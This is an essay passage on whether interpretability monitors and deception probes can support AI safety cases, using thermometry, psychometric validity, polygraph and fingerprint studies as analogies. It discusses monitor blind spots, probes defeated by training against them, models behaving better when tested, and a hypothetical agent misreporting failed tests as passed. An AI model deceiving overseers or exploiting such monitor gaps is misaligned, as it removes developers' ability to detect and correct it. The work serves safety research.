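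It is possible to put a number on how much a silent monitor is worth. Let *q* be the probability that the monitor is blind to whatever kind of sabotage the model would attempt, because the dictionary lacks the feature or because absorption has hidden it. If the model is attempting sabotage, the monitor will stay silent with a probability of at least *q*, no matter how many sessions it watches. If the model is innocent, a good monitor will almost always stay silent. By Bayes' rule,

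$$\text{odds of sabotage after silence}\;\ge\;q\times\text{odds of sabotage before}.$$

Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion of sabotage, or odds of 1 to 9, and puts the probability *q* that the monitor cannot see the relevant kind of sabotage at 50%. However long the monitor stays silent, the odds can fall only to 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. Lowering them further requires evidence that lowers *q*.

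One of the more sympathetic commenters on LessWrong arrived at a similar figure. If researchers found, without much searching, a feature that was necessary for misbehaviour in every one of a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, the commenter would be more than 80% confident that it would catch a real attempt. With a convincing follow-up investigation and a shutdown, that would cut the risk more than fivefold, which is what the formula gives for *q* = 0.2. The commenter doubted that anyone would find such a feature. A fivefold reduction is more than many safety measures achieve, but Nanda suggests that "high reliability" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, which requires *q* = 0.001. Establishing that by testing alone would require about 3,000 model organisms, all representative of the real danger, without a single failure. Even meeting Amodei's 2027 goal would not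 be enough, since a tool that detects "most" problems could still miss nearly half of them.

Grosse's claim is in one respect easier to defend than the one Nanda attacks, because it does not require a developer to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception. A model that can write a convincing villain surely contains something of the kind, and the sketch allows for that. The monitor only has to detect when the model uses such a mechanism against its developer, so the developer could ignore any number of strange but inactive parts of the network. But the claim is still that the model is "unable" to sabotage anything without triggering the monitor. To show that, the developer has to consider every route the model might take, including those that no model organism has used.

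Some readers of Nanda's essay proposed a way around this problem. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could rebuild it from only the parts they understood, which would remove any deception hidden in the other 0.1%. The absence of deception would then follow from how the model was built. But this would require far more complete explanations than any that exist, and the included parts would have to be exactly what they seem. Sparse autoencoders illustrate the first difficulty on a small scale. The activations DeepMind rebuilt with them worked almost as well as the originals on familiar prompts, but noticeably worse on new ones.

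Nanda himself recommends using interpretability as one layer of protection among several. A monitor that takes little compute but misses many problems still adds safety if other checks tend to miss different ones. In terms of the formula, two checks that each fail with probability 0.2 have a 0.04 chance of both failing if their failures are independent, but a 0.2 chance if they fail for the same reason. A developer can often make the checks more independent without a complete theory of either, for instance by combining a monitor of activations with one that reads the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has since moved closer to this approach, with interpretability findings feeding into broader alignment assessments and the company testing its methods on models it has deliberately misaligned.

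## The thermometer and the idea of a valid measurement

People relied on thermometers long before anyone had a sound theory of heat. Daniel Fahrenheit was making dependable ones by the 1720s, but William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not base a definition of temperature on thermodynamics until around 1850. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) examines how scientists tested thermometers in between, when they had no other way to find out the temperature. Interpretability researchers face much the same problem, because nobody can compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with a list of the features that a model uses.

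### Which thermometer is right?

To make a thermometer, choose some property *y* that grows with heat, such as the length of a column of liquid. Mark its value in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between them evenly:

$$t = 100\,\frac{y-y_0}{y_{100}-y_0}.$$

The even division assumes that the liquid expands evenly, which can't be true of every liquid. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 when a mercury one reads 50, and a water thermometer reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, someone would have to plot each liquid's expansion against the true temperature, which they could get only from a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. Inferring a hidden quantity from a visible one requires a law connecting them, and testing that law requires values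 of the hidden quantity.

The problem is harmless for some purposes. A brewer who wants today's mash to be as warm as last week's can use any of the three liquids, as long as he sticks to one. The problem matters for stronger claims, such as that a bath is exactly halfway between the temperatures of melting ice and boiling water.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a scientist from Geneva, tried to produce a known temperature by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He calculated that the mixture should be at 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he assumed that a given amount of heat warms cold water and hot water by the same number of degrees. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture would be hotter than 40, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it would be cooler, in which case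 mercury's 38.6 might have been exactly right. So the experiment could rank the thermometers only if one already accepted De Luc's view of heat.

Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a full theory in 1821. Like many of his contemporaries, he thought that heat was a substance, called caloric. He supposed that a gas of density ρ, whose molecules each hold an amount *c* of free caloric, has pressure $P=K_1\rho^2c^2$ and temperature $T=K_2\rho c^2$, where the *K*s are constants. Together these give $P=(K_1/K_2)\rho T$. Density falls as volume rises, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, and a gas thermometer measures temperature correctly. This conclusion is very nearly correct for air, but caloric does not exist, so what looked like an explanatory theory had justified a good instrument from false premises.

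### Regnault's test

Henri Victor Regnault, a French physicist who published his results in 1847, tried to test thermometers without relying on any theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree in the same circumstances, a requirement he called comparability. This test doesn't require knowing the true temperature. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath read 354 and 360.5, at least one is wrong.

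Regnault found just such a disagreement when he compared mercury thermometers made of different glass (readings in °C):

| Air thermometer | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 149.80 | 150.40 |
| 250 | 250.05 | 253.00 |
| 350 | 354.00 | 360.50 |

Glass expands too, so a mercury thermometer shows how much more the mercury has expanded than its container. Marking two thermometers made of different glass at 0 and 100 would cancel a constant difference between the glasses, but each kind of glass expands unevenly in its own way, so the readings can still differ between those points.

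Regnault also compared two air thermometers, which measure temperature by the rising pressure of enclosed air. The air in one was about three-quarters as dense as the air in the other, and their readings stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C. When he compared air with sulphuric acid gas, the readings differed by almost 3°C at around 320°C, so he could not trust a thermometer merely because it contained a gas.

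Chang calls this approach "minimalist overdetermination" because it determines the same quantity several times while assuming as little as possible about it. Regnault still had to assume that a body has only one temperature at a time. He also used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to correct for the air in the thin tubes of his apparatus. Chang defends this on the grounds that the tubes held so little air that errors there hardly affected the result, and that the test was whether the final readings agreed.

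Regnault had good grounds to reject mercury in glass as a standard for high temperatures, but weaker grounds to accept air. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that he showed the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, which does not prove that it was correct. Thermometers with their needles glued at 20 would pass his test perfectly. If air expands unevenly, two air thermometers will share the error. The NYU slides add that Regnault never established that air expands in proportion to temperature, and that his tests stopped far below furnace temperatures. He was also lucky that no two types of thermometer passed the test and then disagreed with each other, because his method could not have chosen between them.

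Comparability is in one way a lower standard than measured performance, because it doesn't require known answers. But Regnault's readers still learned some of the limits of mercury thermometers from it, including that they were less trustworthy at high temperatures and roughly how large their errors might be. Sparse autoencoders do badly by this standard, since researchers have found that two of them trained on the same data can learn different features.

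### Kelvin's scale and epistemic iteration

Kelvin objected that Regnault's scale still depended on the behaviour of one substance. He used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without mentioning any substance at all. An ideal engine takes heat *Q*₁ from something hot, gives up heat *Q*₂ to something cold and turns the difference into work. In the version Kelvin settled on in the 1850s, the two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the two amounts of heat:

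$$\frac{T_1}{T_2}=\frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

An ideal engine running between boiling water and melting ice would take in about 136.6 units of heat for every 100 it gave up. Boiling water is therefore about 1.366 times as hot as melting ice. If the two are 100 degrees apart, melting ice must be about 273 degrees above absolute zero (100/0.366).

This definition gave temperature a meaning far beyond 340°C, and it made it meaningful to ask how wrong an air thermometer was. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Kelvin and James Joule pushed gases through a porous plug and measured how much their temperature changed. Air changed slightly, where an ideal gas would not have, and from this they calculated a small correction to the air thermometer. Regnault had chosen well because air behaves almost like an ideal gas, though he could not have given that reason.

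But Joule and Kelvin measured the change with ordinary thermometers, whose errors they were trying to correct. Chang argues that this kind of circularity can be harmless, because science often proceeds by what he calls epistemic iteration. Researchers start from an imperfect position and use what they learn from it to correct that position, as The HPS Podcast explains in introducing an interview with him. De Luc's work on boiling is an example. Makers had marked their thermometers in boiling water, assuming that it always boils at the same temperature. De Luc used such thermometers to discover that the boiling point varies. He found that drops of water in hot oil could reach 112°C before they exploded into vapour, as the NYU slides recount. Scientists kept the thermometer but took the reading in the steam, where the temperature is much steadier.

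Iteration works when the first instrument is nearly right. Suppose that an air thermometer needs a correction of 0.3°C, and that researchers using uncorrected thermometers get the size of this correction wrong by 1%. The corrected instrument is then off by only 0.003°C, and repeating the work with corrected instruments reduces the error further. But if a deception probe actually responds to the length of an answer, and researchers use it to pick training examples for a better probe, the new probe may only be better at detecting length.

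Philosophers disagree about how much theory must come before measurement. Mariam Thalos argues that establishing a quantity as measurable is, in an important sense, prior to theorising, though not necessarily earlier in time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*, Eran Tal reports wide agreement that readings mean nothing without some assumptions about the quantity, such as how people can manipulate it and how it relates to other quantities. Regnault's success suggests that these assumptions can be minimal, at least when the aim is only to eliminate bad instruments.

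### Calibration and the model behind it

Metrologists, who study measurement, have turned these lessons into definitions. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, quoted in CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?*, divides calibration into two steps. A laboratory first uses the instrument, under specified conditions, to measure standards with known values and uncertainties. It then uses the results to work out a rule for converting new readings into measurements. The edition from OIML (2012), the international organisation for legal metrology, defines measurement uncertainty as a non-negative number describing the spread of values attributed to a quantity, given the information used. NIST (2015), the American standards institute, also treats uncertainty as a description of what someone knows about the true value.

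The hypothetical company's probe caught 90 of 100 known lies about trivia. Allowing only for chance, its sensitivity is between about 83% and 94%, and a larger test would narrow that range. A metrologist would object that this range applies only to trivia. Lies about code fall outside the specified conditions, and the probe's sensitivity to them might be anywhere from almost zero to 94%.

Tal (2017) argues in *Calibration* that calibration is a form of modelling. On this view, people calibrate an instrument by modelling how it interacts with its surroundings, then deriving predictions from the model and testing them. For example, someone measuring a shelf with a steel rule on a hot day uses a theory of how steel expands to correct for the rule's expansion. The same mark on the rule can therefore give different lengths, depending on what the model includes. Similarly, a number from a probe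 can be read in different ways until someone specifies what else might have affected it.

Tal also argues, against a common view, that calibration does not strictly require standards, though they are useful. This is promising for measuring deception in a language model, where trusted examples are scarce. But without standards, calibration depends more on the model of the instrument. A laboratory with plenty of melting ice can calibrate a thermometer while knowing very little about mercury, but without any fixed points it would need to know a good deal about what the thermometer responds to.

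Extending an instrument beyond its tested range raises the same problem. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, asks how anyone knows that two instruments which agree where their ranges overlap still measure the same quantity outside the overlap. Tal answers that scientists have to assume it. Jalloh thinks physics can sometimes do better, because both sides of a physical equation must have the same dimensions. A gauge for very high pressures has to measure force per area, so a mismatch in dimensions would reveal an error without comparison to another gauge. A probe's score has no dimensions, so a developer who tests a probe on trivia and then uses it on code can't check it this way.

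### What would make a deception score valid?

Psychologists have long measured properties for which they have no reference point like melting ice. When an independent criterion exists, they can validate a test simply by correlating its scores with that criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed the harder case in which no criterion is adequate. They proposed that researchers state how the property should relate to other properties and to behaviour, and then test those predictions. They called these expected relations a nomological network, which Trochim, in *The Nomological Network*, glosses as a "lawful network". Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure, and on this account the evidence for it grows as predictions from the network come true.

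For a deception score, the network would have to distinguish deception from its neighbours. Suppose that a model deceives when it tries to make someone believe what it represents as false. The predictions then differ from those for two properties that a careless researcher might measure instead:

| What the model does | Score if the tool measures deception | Score if it measures false statements | Score if it measures lying as a topic |
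|---|---|---|---|
| Tells its operator that failed tests passed | High | High | Low |
| Repeats a myth that it learned as fact | Low | High | Low |
| Misleads its operator using only true statements | High | Low | Low |
| Summarises a novel about a con man | Low | Low | High |

The trivia lies resemble the top row, where deception and false statements produce the same score. A few dozen cases from the middle rows might help us tell the two apart. Agreement with other methods would also count as evidence, if those methods do not share the same faults.

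Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argued that this approach confuses what validity is with how people find out about it. They define a test as valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A calendar illustrates their objection. In London the date correlates well with the temperature, and also with thermometer readings, ice cream sales and heating bills, so a calendar would fit a plausible network of predictions. But warming a room does not change the date, so by their definition a calendar is not a valid test of temperature.

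Under this definition, the company would need to show that its model has an internal state that can properly be called deception. If several unrelated mechanisms all produce misleading text, a single score may not measure any one attribute. The company would also need to change whether the model deceives, keep everything else as constant as it can, and check whether the score changes too. Most steering experiments instead change activations and observe the effect on behaviour.

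Cronbach and Meehl could reply that Borsboom and colleagues state a condition without saying how to check it. Anyone testing whether deception causes the score will run experiments that belong in a good network anyway. The 2004 definition is still useful for a safety case because it clarifies the warrant's claim that the score stayed low because the model was not deceiving anyone. A developer who offers only correlations has not yet supported that claim.

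The older approach has not always worked in practice either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Measurement theory reaches AI

AI researchers have applied these ideas mostly to tests of capability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies psychologists' kinds of validity to language model benchmarks, and stresses them most for abstract abilities such as reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct that nobody can observe directly. Tests of the same capability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of different capabilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) applies Cronbach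 and Meehl's demand to these benchmarks. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares attempts to detect dishonesty or scheming with the measurement of psychological traits, and calls the field nascent.

Regnault's problem also arises when researchers use language models to label public statements, such as responses to a government consultation. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) argues that the labels may be repeatable and match those of human readers, yet record what an organisation wanted to say in public rather than the attitudes a survey would find. The model and the readers agree because they are reading the same strategic text.

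*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) starts from the principle that every inference about internal representations depends on how researchers measured them. One of its examples is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones matter. The answer can vary with how they corrupt the input and score the output.

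The closest thing to Regnault's work is Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, which measures how individual neurons respond to elements of the Python language in a small coding model, OpenCoder-1.5B. For the word "for", Wilam generates one set of prompts in which it starts a loop and another in which it appears elsewhere, for example in a comment. The names, nesting and surrounding code vary at the rates found in about 253,000 real Python files. A third set, of ordinary code, supplies each neuron's usual mean μ₀ and spread σ₀. Wilam rescales every activation *x* to

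$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

and subtracts the average for the second set from the average for the first. A result of 2 means that the neuron responds to the loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than to the word alone.

Wilam then regenerates all the prompts and compares the two lists of results. The distance between them, √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine similarity of the lists, is the unit of noise. Wilam also shuffles the labels of the two prompt sets, and the readings can be used only if the real result clearly exceeds the shuffled one. The glued needle would fail this check, although it would pass Regnault's.

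Wilam states the method's limits unusually well. Reweighting the prompts to a different mixture of surroundings typically moved the result by 2.34 noise units, so a reading holds for the declared mixture but may not hold for another. The two batteries also share the same basic code patterns, as Regnault's two thermometers shared air, so their agreement cannot rule out an error that comes from those patterns. Wilam could also use a parser to determine with certainty whether a "for" starts a loop, a check that researchers studying deception lack.

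### Where models differ from mercury

A thermometer cools a cup of tea slightly by drawing heat from it, but physicists can calculate the effect and correct for it. Copying a model's activations doesn't change them at all, but developers can make a probe less useful by acting on its readings. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models are deceptive and that a probe can detect five of those. If the developer discards the five and releases one of the other 95, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 10% to about 5%. But the probe can't detect any of the five deceptive models that remain, so running it again will reveal nothing. Training a model against the probe could have a similar effect, even if the developer discards no models. Thermometers don't have this problem, because discarding some samples of water doesn't change how the rest boil.

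Regnault's substances were also stable. Air behaves today as it did in 1847, so physicists can still use his tables. About 80 years passed between De Luc's mixing experiments and the work of Joule and Kelvin, and every correction in that time applied to the same mercury and air. A new language model may represent things differently from the last one, so researchers who iterate slowly could end up correcting an instrument for a model that nobody uses any more.

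Temperature was also easy to control. People could make a pan hotter, and feel that it was hotter, before they could explain what heat was. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but those lies raise the same doubt as the flaws deliberately trained into model organisms.

Finally, deception may not be one quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call *Ballung* concepts, such as poverty, which have fuzzy, shifting boundaries and lose meaning when reduced to a single scale. Cartwright and Runhardt recommend several measures for different purposes. If deception is like poverty, a developer may do better with a narrow claim than with a general deception score. The hypothetical company only needs to know whether its agent lies about test results, so it can rerun the tests and compare the results with the agent's reports. This would give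 the company something close to a fixed point, although it would not show whether a false report was a lie or a mistake.

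## The polygraph and fingerprint comparison

American scientific reviewers have twice judged a detection method that practitioners used every day but could not fully explain. A National Research Council committee concluded in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) that the polygraph can tell lies from truth much better than chance, but advised against relying on it to screen federal employees. One of its main reasons was the lack of a well-supported theory of how the test works. In 2016, a White House advisory council accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, although nobody could say exactly how examiners reach their decisions. The cases on which researchers had tested each method help explain why the verdicts differed.

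### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. The examiner has to infer lying from these measurements. In one common format, the examiner asks "relevant" questions about the matter under investigation and "comparison" questions about something vaguer, such as whether the person ever stole from someone who trusted them. Most people have something to hide when asked the comparison questions, so an innocent person should react to them at least as strongly as to the relevant questions, while a guilty person should react more strongly to the relevant ones.

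This reasoning assumes that lying causes psychological arousal, that the arousal changes the body in ways the instrument records, and that the scoring picks out the changes that came from lying. The National Research Council committee saw weaknesses at each step. People's bodies respond differently to stress, and someone who fears a false accusation may produce the same chart as someone who fears getting caught. The committee called the theoretical rationale "quite weak" and found no serious attempt at construct validation. Polygraph researchers had mostly counted how often the test was right.

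### How often it was right

The committee found 57 studies good enough to use, all about specific incidents such as a theft. It summarised each with an accuracy index equivalent to the AUROC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The National Research Council reports a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. The polygraph therefore performed respectably in these studies, despite having so little theory behind it.

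But the results varied a great deal. When researchers set the threshold so that about 10% of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43% to 100% across studies. The committee found that test format, sample size, study quality and funding source explained little of this variation. Someone planning to use the polygraph in a new setting could not have predicted whether its detection rate would be near the top or the bottom of that range.

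The committee also thought that the studies overstated the test's accuracy in practice. Laboratory researchers mostly recruited volunteers such as students and military trainees, had some of them commit a mock crime, and tested them immediately, with little at stake. Field studies had real suspects but often no independent way to establish the truth, so many relied on confessions. Suppose that 100 guilty suspects take the test and 60 fail. The examiners press those 60 to confess, and 50 do, while the 40 who passed go home. A study that includes only the 50 who confessed will report a sensitivity of 100%, because all of them failed the test, when the real figure is 60%.

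An AI developer could make the same mistake by checking a tool only against the misbehaviour that the tool helped to find.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee was mainly interested in screening at the US Department of Energy's weapons laboratories, where almost everyone who takes the test is loyal. It imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is more than it expected from the polygraph in the field. The agency can then choose a strict threshold or a lenient one:

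| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Loyal employees flagged per spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |

The last row follows from a general formula. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of people who are guilty), *s* the test's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Out of *N* people, the test catches *sbN* guilty ones and flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* innocent ones, so

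$$\frac{\text{innocent people flagged}}{\text{guilty people caught}}=\frac{f}{s}\times\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

At the strict threshold, *s* is 0.8, *f* is about 0.16 and *b* is 0.001, which gives 0.2 × 999, or about 200. The first factor depends on the test and its threshold, and the second only on the share of examinees who are guilty. If half are guilty, as may be true of criminal suspects, the second factor is 1, and the same test flags one innocent person for every five guilty ones. A suspect who fails is then 83% likely to be guilty, whereas an employee who fails is about 0.5% likely to be a spy. To flag only one loyal employee per spy, the laboratories would need a test that caught 80% of spies and had a false-positive rate of 0.08%, about 200 times lower than this test's.

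Doctors can follow up an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council committee pointed out that no such follow-up test exists for spies, and advised agencies that insisted on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. A developer can follow up when a monitor flags a conversation, because a person can read it.

A pass is more relevant to a safety case than a fail, because it supports a claim that something is absent. Before the test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing at the strict threshold lowers this to about 1 in 4,200. Passing at the lenient threshold lowers it only to about 1 in 1,245, which hardly justifies the test. The committee thought several agencies used fairly lenient thresholds, and worried that officials would trust passes at those thresholds and relax their other precautions.

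Polygraph examiners dispute the committee's view of their accuracy. *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing*, a review on the website of their American professional association, gives a mean accuracy of 0.89 for tests about specific events and 0.85 for screening tests that cover several issues. If the second figure means that the test correctly classifies 85% of liars and 85% of truth-tellers, then with one spy per 1,000 employees it would still flag about 176 loyal employees for each spy it caught.

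### Why the record did not extend to screening

The base-rate calculation assumes a value for the test's sensitivity to spies, which nobody had measured because nobody can assemble a few hundred known spies and test them. The committee had only the specific-incident studies, and it gave several reasons why screening would be harder.

A polygraph screener does not know what an employee might be hiding, and so has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. One employee may remember carrying a badly wrapped report out of a secure area for a minute and have a physical reaction to the question, while another who did the same thing may not react because they don't think of it as a violation.

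The agencies had not settled what counted as a correct result. The National Research Council describes 85 people, among the first 2,000 in the Energy Department's programme, who reacted strongly to the questions and then admitted to minor infractions. Some officials counted these as successes, although they were false alarms if the purpose was to find spies. The council's committee had also repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction, so the same questioning might have drawn just as many admissions from people who had passed.

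The committee therefore turned to theory. It argued that a good record shows a test works for people and situations like those in the record, and that trusting the test elsewhere requires an account of the mechanism with evidence for each step. Airport X-ray machines have such an account, because physicists know how different materials appear in an X-ray image. That is a reason to expect the machine to reveal a gun in a kind of bag that nobody has tried. The polygraph had no comparable account. Examinees may also try to defeat the test, and a record compiled from people who did not try is little evidence of how often they would succeed.

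The committee wanted a theory only where there were no suitable cases to count. It accepted that a set of physiological measures might be accurate enough to be useful in some settings despite a weak theory, and it did not dismiss the results of polygraph tests about specific incidents. Congress told the Energy Department to revise its programme in light of the review, but the options listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still ranged from expanding the programme to abolishing polygraph screening.

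### Fingerprints and the examiner as a black box

Fingerprints from a crime scene, called latent prints, are often partial or smudged. An examiner marks features such as the points where a ridge ends or splits, compares them with a clean print from a known person, and declares an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners have no common rule for how much similarity is enough. Some require eight or twelve matching features, while others use no fixed number.

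For decades practitioners described fingerprint comparison as infallible. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the FBI's error rate was one in 11 million, because it knew of only one mistake in 11 million identifications. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology pointed out in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* that this assumes every mistake had been discovered, when in real cases nobody has the right answer to check against. The known mistake came after the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, when an FBI examiner matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, a man in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". The FBI held him for two weeks before it accepted that the print was not his.

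PCAST asked whether fingerprint comparison had "foundational validity". A method has this if empirical studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, all at measured levels that suit the intended use. PCAST used a separate term, "validity as applied", for whether a particular examiner used the method properly on a particular print.

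If a method consists of precisely defined steps, researchers can test each step. But the crucial steps in fingerprint comparison take place in the examiner's head, so PCAST concluded that only a black-box study could establish its validity. In such a study, researchers give many examiners many pairs of prints from known sources and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners decided. On the scale of understanding used for interpretability tools, this kind of evidence is measured performance, the lowest grade. PCAST considered such evidence indispensable and thought that training, experience, certification and professional consensus could not replace it.

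Theory could not replace counting errors. In 1984 researchers measured 397 bites in wax and calculated that the chance of two people's bitemarks agreeing on all their measurements was less than one in six trillion. They had assumed, without evidence, that the measurements were independent. When others compared 344 dental casts in 2010, they found 32 five-tooth matches, although the theoretical model gave odds of less than one in a million of finding even one. DNA analysis has a much better theory, from which analysts can calculate the chance of a coincidental match. But PCAST noted that even in DNA analysis, mistakes by people and equipment may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches, and analysts can learn how often those mistakes happen only by counting them.

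### Two studies with very different answers

PCAST found only two suitable studies designed to test the accuracy of fingerprint comparison. In the first, which FBI scientists and collaborators published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744 pairs. To find misleading pairs, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for close matches from the wrong person, like those a police search might turn up. The second study, which the Miami-Dade police department completed in 2014, did not select look-alikes this way, so its pairs should have been easier to judge.

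| | FBI study | Miami-Dade study |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications | 6 of 3,628 | 42 of 995 |
| Measured rate | 0.17% (1 in 604) | 4.2% (1 in 24) |
| Upper 95% confidence bound | 0.33% (1 in 306) | 5.4% (1 in 18) |

PCAST wanted juries to hear the upper bound, which is the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the results. Both rates exclude inconclusive answers, because the evidence that reaches a court usually comes from an examiner who reached a conclusion. PCAST gave the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers. Its error rate would be 1% if the inconclusive results were counted, even though every match it declared would be wrong.

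The Miami-Dade researchers suspected that 35 of their 42 errors were clerical. Without those, the rate falls to 0.7%, with an upper bound of 1 in 73. PCAST reported this figure but objected to removing errors after seeing the results, and clerical errors can also lead to someone being imprisoned.

The measured error rates differ by a factor of about 25. Suppose that one in ten of a laboratory's comparisons involves the true source, and that examiners correctly identify 92.5% of those, as in the FBI study. The base-rate formula then gives about one false identification for every 60 correct ones at the FBI study's error rate, and about 25 for every 60 at the Miami-Dade rate.

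PCAST nonetheless found the method foundationally valid, provided that examiners report these limits. It required no theory of how examiners decide, but it did use research on their behavior. FBI scientists had found that in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked on the latent print after seeing the print that seemed to match. In an earlier experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years before, and led them to believe that the pair came from the Mayfield mistake. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match. Since the prints were the same, something else had affected the examiners' conclusions. PCAST therefore recommended that examiners record their analysis of the latent print before they see a suspect's, and that laboratories keep irrelevant case information from them.

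### Objections and newer studies

Some critics thought PCAST too harsh. A comment in *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016), on a blog about forensic science and law, points out that a two-sided confidence interval also includes error rates below the measured one, so quoting only the upper bound gives one side of the uncertainty. PCAST preferred the upper bound because it thought a jury would do more harm by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it. A safety reviewer who starts by assuming a system is unsafe has a similar reason to prefer it.

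The Justice Department argued that the FBI's verification procedures would have caught an error rate like Miami-Dade's. It also proposed multiplying the error rates of two examiners who check the same print, which would give 0.18% if each had a rate of 4.2%. PCAST replied that a hard pair may fool both examiners, so their errors may not be independent. Some evidence supported the department, since second examiners in Miami reviewed 15 of the false identifications and repeated none. PCAST thought 15 cases were too few to be conclusive, and wanted someone to measure the error rate of the whole procedure, including verification.

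Others thought PCAST was too lenient. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, accept that examiners can be very accurate but argue that fingerprint comparison is not yet valid in PCAST's sense, because examiners don't share a single method. The studies tested examiners who used a mixture of personal habits and standards, so nobody can tell which habits produced the low error rates or whether a given examiner shares them. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* adds that little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in real cases.

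Quigley-McBride and Blackall compare fingerprint examiners with eyewitnesses, who are far less accurate. About a third of witnesses in real cases pick someone from a line-up whom the police know to be innocent. But decades of experiments have shown which line-up procedures reduce mistakes, so Quigley-McBride and Blackall rank the science of eyewitness identification above that of fingerprint comparison. In terms of the five grades, eyewitness researchers have more causal evidence than fingerprint researchers, even though the method they study is less accurate. Their criticism of fingerprint comparison would apply less to a probe, because a developer can fix the probe's weights and alarm level, so its performance record at least belongs to a definite procedure.

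Newer studies suggest that the error rate depends heavily on the difficulty of the prints. Jay Koehler and Shiquan Liu studied a proficiency test that 125 fingerprint agencies had to take, which included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. According to Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), 17 of 107 responses to one pair (15.9%) and 27 of 96 responses to the other (28.1%) were false identifications. Two pairs are too few to give a general error rate, but they show how misleading an average can be for the hardest cases. Such pairs are becoming more common because a larger database is more likely to contain someone whose print resembles the one from the crime scene.

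FBI researchers and collaborators repeated their study in 2022 with pairs from searches of the FBI's current database. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), by Hicklin and colleagues, draws on more than 14,000 responses from 156 examiners. The notes to *Episode 282* of a fingerprint podcast give the study's sensitivity as 63% and its specificity as 70%. Both figures count every undecided answer as a failure, which makes them look alarming beside the older ones. Quigley-McBride and Blackall put false identifications generally below 1% when examiners work under good conditions, and say missed matches are more frequent. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reports the same imbalance in a study of palm prints, with 0.7% false identifications and 9.5% false exclusions.

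In all these studies the examiners knew they were being tested, which may have made them more cautious, much as a language model may behave better when it recognises an evaluation. PCAST suggested slipping test prints into ordinary casework. The Houston Forensic Science Center did this for two and a half years, with 376 prints in 144 invented cases. CSAFE, a research centre for forensic statistics, reports that Houston's examiners made no false identifications. But they also judged that 41% of the prints had no match, even though the source was on file. The results are therefore much more reassuring about the matches Houston's examiners report than about their findings of no match.

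### Known answers and real cases

Researchers can make a fingerprint with a known source by asking someone to touch a glass. They can then smudge it and search a police database for look-alikes to create a test that closely resembles the real task. This is why PCAST could accept a count of errors without a theory. But PCAST also required examiners who testify to check that the print in the case is similar in quality to those in the studies, because a record from clear prints offers little support for an identification from a smeared one.

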